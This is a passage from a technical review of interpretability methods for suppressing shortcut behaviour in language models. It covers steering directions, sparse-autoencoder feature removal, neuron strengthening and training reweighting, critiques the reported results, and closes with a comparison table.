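| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro, memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.2% → 33.5% | 49.0% → 53.1% | 41.1% → 48.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.2% → 44.7% | 61.9% → 63.5% | 37.5% → 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.8% → 21.7% | 35.1% → 36.2% | 37.8% → 43.6% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 11.3% → 16.5% | 11.5% → 12.3% | 19.4% → 25.0% |

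Some of these gains are large, but they depend on knowing the type of question. Hong and colleagues used a positive $\alpha$ for the reasoning sets and a negative $\alpha$ for the memory sets. In practice, someone would have to classify each question before the model answers it.

A deeper problem is that the direction separates kinds of question, not necessarily ways of answering them. A GSM8K problem whose solution the model has memorised still counts as a reasoning question in the average. The direction might therefore represent what a question seems to require, regardless of how the model answers it. It separates the two sets across subjects, languages and answer formats, so it isn't just a sign of one topic, but it could still reflect the kind of question rather than the way the model answers.

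The best evidence that pushing along the direction affects the models' method comes from GSM-Symbolic, which contains 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with numbers and other details changed. Pushing towards recall lowered accuracy more on these new versions than on GSM8K itself, where a slight push raised it a little. One would expect this if the models had memorised some GSM8K solutions. But the new versions might be harder, and any disturbance might lower accuracy more on harder problems. Pushing along random directions of the same length would help to rule that out.

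Another experiment used 184 questions that Llama 3 8B had answered incorrectly and whose position on the direction disagreed with GPT-4o's rating. Pushing them to the other side raised accuracy from 0% to 21%, but since every answer was wrong to begin with, no disturbance could have lowered accuracy.

One of these questions gives the speed $v$ of a sound wave of frequency $f$ and asks for the speed of one of frequency $4f$. The model reasoned that the wavelength is a quarter as long and answered $v/4$, without accounting for the frequency being four times as high. When pushed towards recall, it correctly answered that the speed doesn't depend on frequency. Recalling a fact can be the right method, so removing everything on the "memory" side of this direction would be a poor way to remove shortcuts.

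### Removing features that a person can read

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + e$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is a direction, $f_i(x)$ is its strength, and $e$ is the remaining error. On any given input, $f_i(x)$ is zero for most $i$. Researchers call the dictionary entries features. Ideally, each feature represents one concept, so someone could remove "female pronoun" without also removing "hospital", even if both concepts use the same neurons.

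*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) introduced SHIFT, a method for suppressing features in a classifier. The first step is to find the features that affect the classifier's output. A person then examines the texts on which each feature is active, and the classifier runs without the features that the person considers irrelevant to the task.

Their test uses Bias in Bios, a set of professional biographies. In the training data, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so a classifier can learn to detect gender instead of profession. The balanced test data contain equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. On these data, a classifier that relies only on gender identifies profession with 50% accuracy, and gender can be inferred from its answers with 100% accuracy. For a classifier that relies only on profession, the figures are 100%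 and 50%.

Accuracy on the training data can't distinguish these two classifiers. SHIFT can still work because a person judges what each feature means, which doesn't require examples where the correlation doesn't hold. This is its main advantage over methods that score components by their effects.

The same experiment shows why neurons are harder to use this way. The researchers couldn't interpret the influential neurons' activation patterns, so nobody could choose which neurons to remove by reading examples. For comparison, *Sparse Feature Circuits* removes neurons that push towards gender on the balanced data. This gives the neuron method an unfair advantage over SHIFT, which doesn't use those data.

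A later paper, *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), trains specialised autoencoders for rare concepts and reports that removing features accounts for most of the improvement on the biographies. But an automatic search over 1 to 200 features, guided by the balanced data, replaces the person who chose what to remove. The result therefore shows how well feature removal can work with good choices, but not whether a person would make them. The specialised autoencoders also capture some of what an ordinary one leaves in the error $e$, where any information about gender survives the removal of every feature.

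*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) adds a simple classifier trained directly on the features as a useful baseline. If this classifier did as well as SHIFT, there would be little reason to trace a circuit first. All three works test the method on the same biographies, and choosing between two professions involves no multi-step reasoning.

### Strengthening the sound method

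One can also strengthen the shortcut's competitor instead of weakening the shortcut. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that planted triggers in prompts, did this in *Enhancing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Neuron Activation Differential Analysis*. They had models write several solutions to each problem in the MATH training set and sorted the solutions by quality. They removed those that reached the right answer through faulty steps, then scored each neuron by dividing its average activation on good solutions by its average on bad ones. Finally, they multiplied the activations of the top-scoring neurons by 1.1.

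Strengthening the selected neurons raised average accuracy on MATH by 1.9 to 2.5 points in all five models, including from 47.7% to 50.1% in Llama 3.2 3B. Strengthening random neurons left that model at 47.4%. Setting the selected neurons to zero made it fail almost completely, but this doesn't show that they serve only reasoning. The final layer contains more of them than any other layer, and the model may need them to write any sensible text.

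Strengthening the sound method by a factor of 1.1 can change only close decisions. If a shortcut adds 3 to the logit of a wrong answer and the sound method adds 2.8 to that of the right one, the factor raises 2.8 to 3.08, which is enough to reverse the outcome. If the sound method adds only 2, its contribution rises to 2.2 and the wrong answer still wins.

Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, change only 50 neurons. They select neurons whose average activation is positive in correct solutions and negative in wrong ones, or the reverse, and push those activations towards their values in correct solutions. They intervene only when a classifier predicts from the model's early activations that the model will fail, because steering every answer made some correct answers wrong.

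They report gains of over 13 points for Qwen3-1.7B on two sets of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Each gain is three more correct answers, from 11 to 14 out of 23 and from 9 to 12 out of 22. Gains on larger tests are small, such as 0.8 points on GSM8K. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained only about one point on each AIME set under the developers' recommended sampling settings, less than the variation between runs.

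Neither study checks whether the models rely less on any particular shortcut. A neuron that is more active in correct solutions could also help the model recall them.

### Changing the training instead

The method of Zheng and colleagues combines suppression with a little training. (Their "neurons" are units in a classifier's final representation, not hidden units in an MLP.) For texts of class $y$, they score unit $i$ by

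$$\delta_i^y = \text{median}(a_i \mid \text{wrong}) - \text{median}(a_i \mid \text{right})$$

A unit with a median activation of 1.8 on misclassified texts and 0.4 on correctly classified ones scores 1.4. The method zeroes every unit that scores above zero for some class, then retrains the last layer to work without them. This requires class labels but no labels for the cue.

They tested it on BERT with two datasets. In MultiNLI, the model decides how two sentences are related, and negation words are the cue. In CivilComments, the model detects toxic comments, and mentions of demographic groups are the cue. The table shows accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of class and cue.

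| Training | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Last layer retrained, no units zeroed | 63.4% | 81.5% |
| Last layer retrained, units zeroed | 72.1% | 82.4% |

On CivilComments, almost all of the gain comes from retraining on equal numbers of each class. Zeroing units contributes much more on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell by 1.3 points on MultiNLI and 3.4 on CivilComments, because the cue no longer helps on examples where it points to the correct label.

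In a test on photographs of faces, zeroing the units raised worst-group accuracy from 73.0% to 87.3%, but scaling their activations to a fifth didn't help, probably because the last layer can undo the scaling by learning weights five times as large. Anyone who trains a model further after scaling down shortcut neurons could have the same problem.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, try to stop a model from learning the shortcut in the first place. For each training example, they measure its alignment $A$, the cosine similarity between its gradient and the gradient on validation data that follow the true rule. They also measure $R$, the share of the gradient that comes from answer tokens instead of reasoning tokens. With their settings, the example's weight in training is

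$$w = e^{-3S}, \qquad S = \max(0,\ 0.3 - A) + \max(0,\ R - 0.5)$$

An example with $A = 0.1$ and $R = 0.7$ has $S = 0.4$ and a weight of about 0.3. They also remove parts of the gradients they consider harmful.

In one of the three artificial tasks, the model decides whether $a + b$ is at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether $a$ is at least 5. Ordinary training gave 77.6% accuracy overall but only 3.2% on problems where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The new method raised these figures to 98.0% and 95.8%. Averaged over the three tasks, accuracy on such problems rose from 19.4% to 87.9%.

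These figures are impressive for a model with only 3.2 million parameters, but it is unclear whether they carry over to large models. The method also needs 500 validation problems that follow the true rule, and none of the eleven methods in the comparison simply trains on those problems.

One formula looks wrong as printed. When $A$ is below 0.3, the method removes the part of the example's gradient that lies along the validation gradient, which makes sense if $A$ is negative. But if the validation gradient is (1, 0) and the example's gradient is (1, 5), then $A$ is about 0.2, and the method removes the 1, the only part that would have improved validation performance.

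### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Data needed | Precision | Side effects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling heads | Inputs with the cue and with a neutral replacement | High for a cue at one position | At most 0.6 points on reviews without the cue | Clear, but for one planted type of cue in GPT-2 |
| Steering along a direction | Two sets of questions, and the type of each new question | Low, since it affects a whole kind of question | A push the wrong way lowers accuracy | Gains in four models, but the direction's meaning is disputed here |
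| Removing features | A sparse autoencoder and a person to judge its features | High if each feature has one meaning | Depends on the person's choices | Mostly one dataset |
| Strengthening neurons | Good and bad solutions to the same problems | Aims at no particular shortcut | Steering random neurons lowered AIME scores | Small gains in accuracy |
| Changing the training | Labelled data kept apart from the training set | Depends on how well those data expose the shortcut | Average accuracy can fall slightly | Good for classifiers, untested on reasoning in large models |

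Disabling heads is the best first choice when the cue is known and has a definite place in the text, because it is easy to swap the cue and measure the side effects. Removing features is a better choice when the cue and the right answer always occur together in the available data, since a person can still tell their features apart. Retraining should probably come first if the model can be retrained and there are labelled data that break the link between the cue and the right answer, as retraining even one layer can help a great deal. Strengthening neurons makes sense when the aim is higher accuracy and nobody has identified a shortcut. The reasoning direction is more useful for investigating a model than for correcting it. Neuron suppression still suits a shortcut with no fixed place in the text, such as a memorised solution, if a clean reference model can supply the activations.
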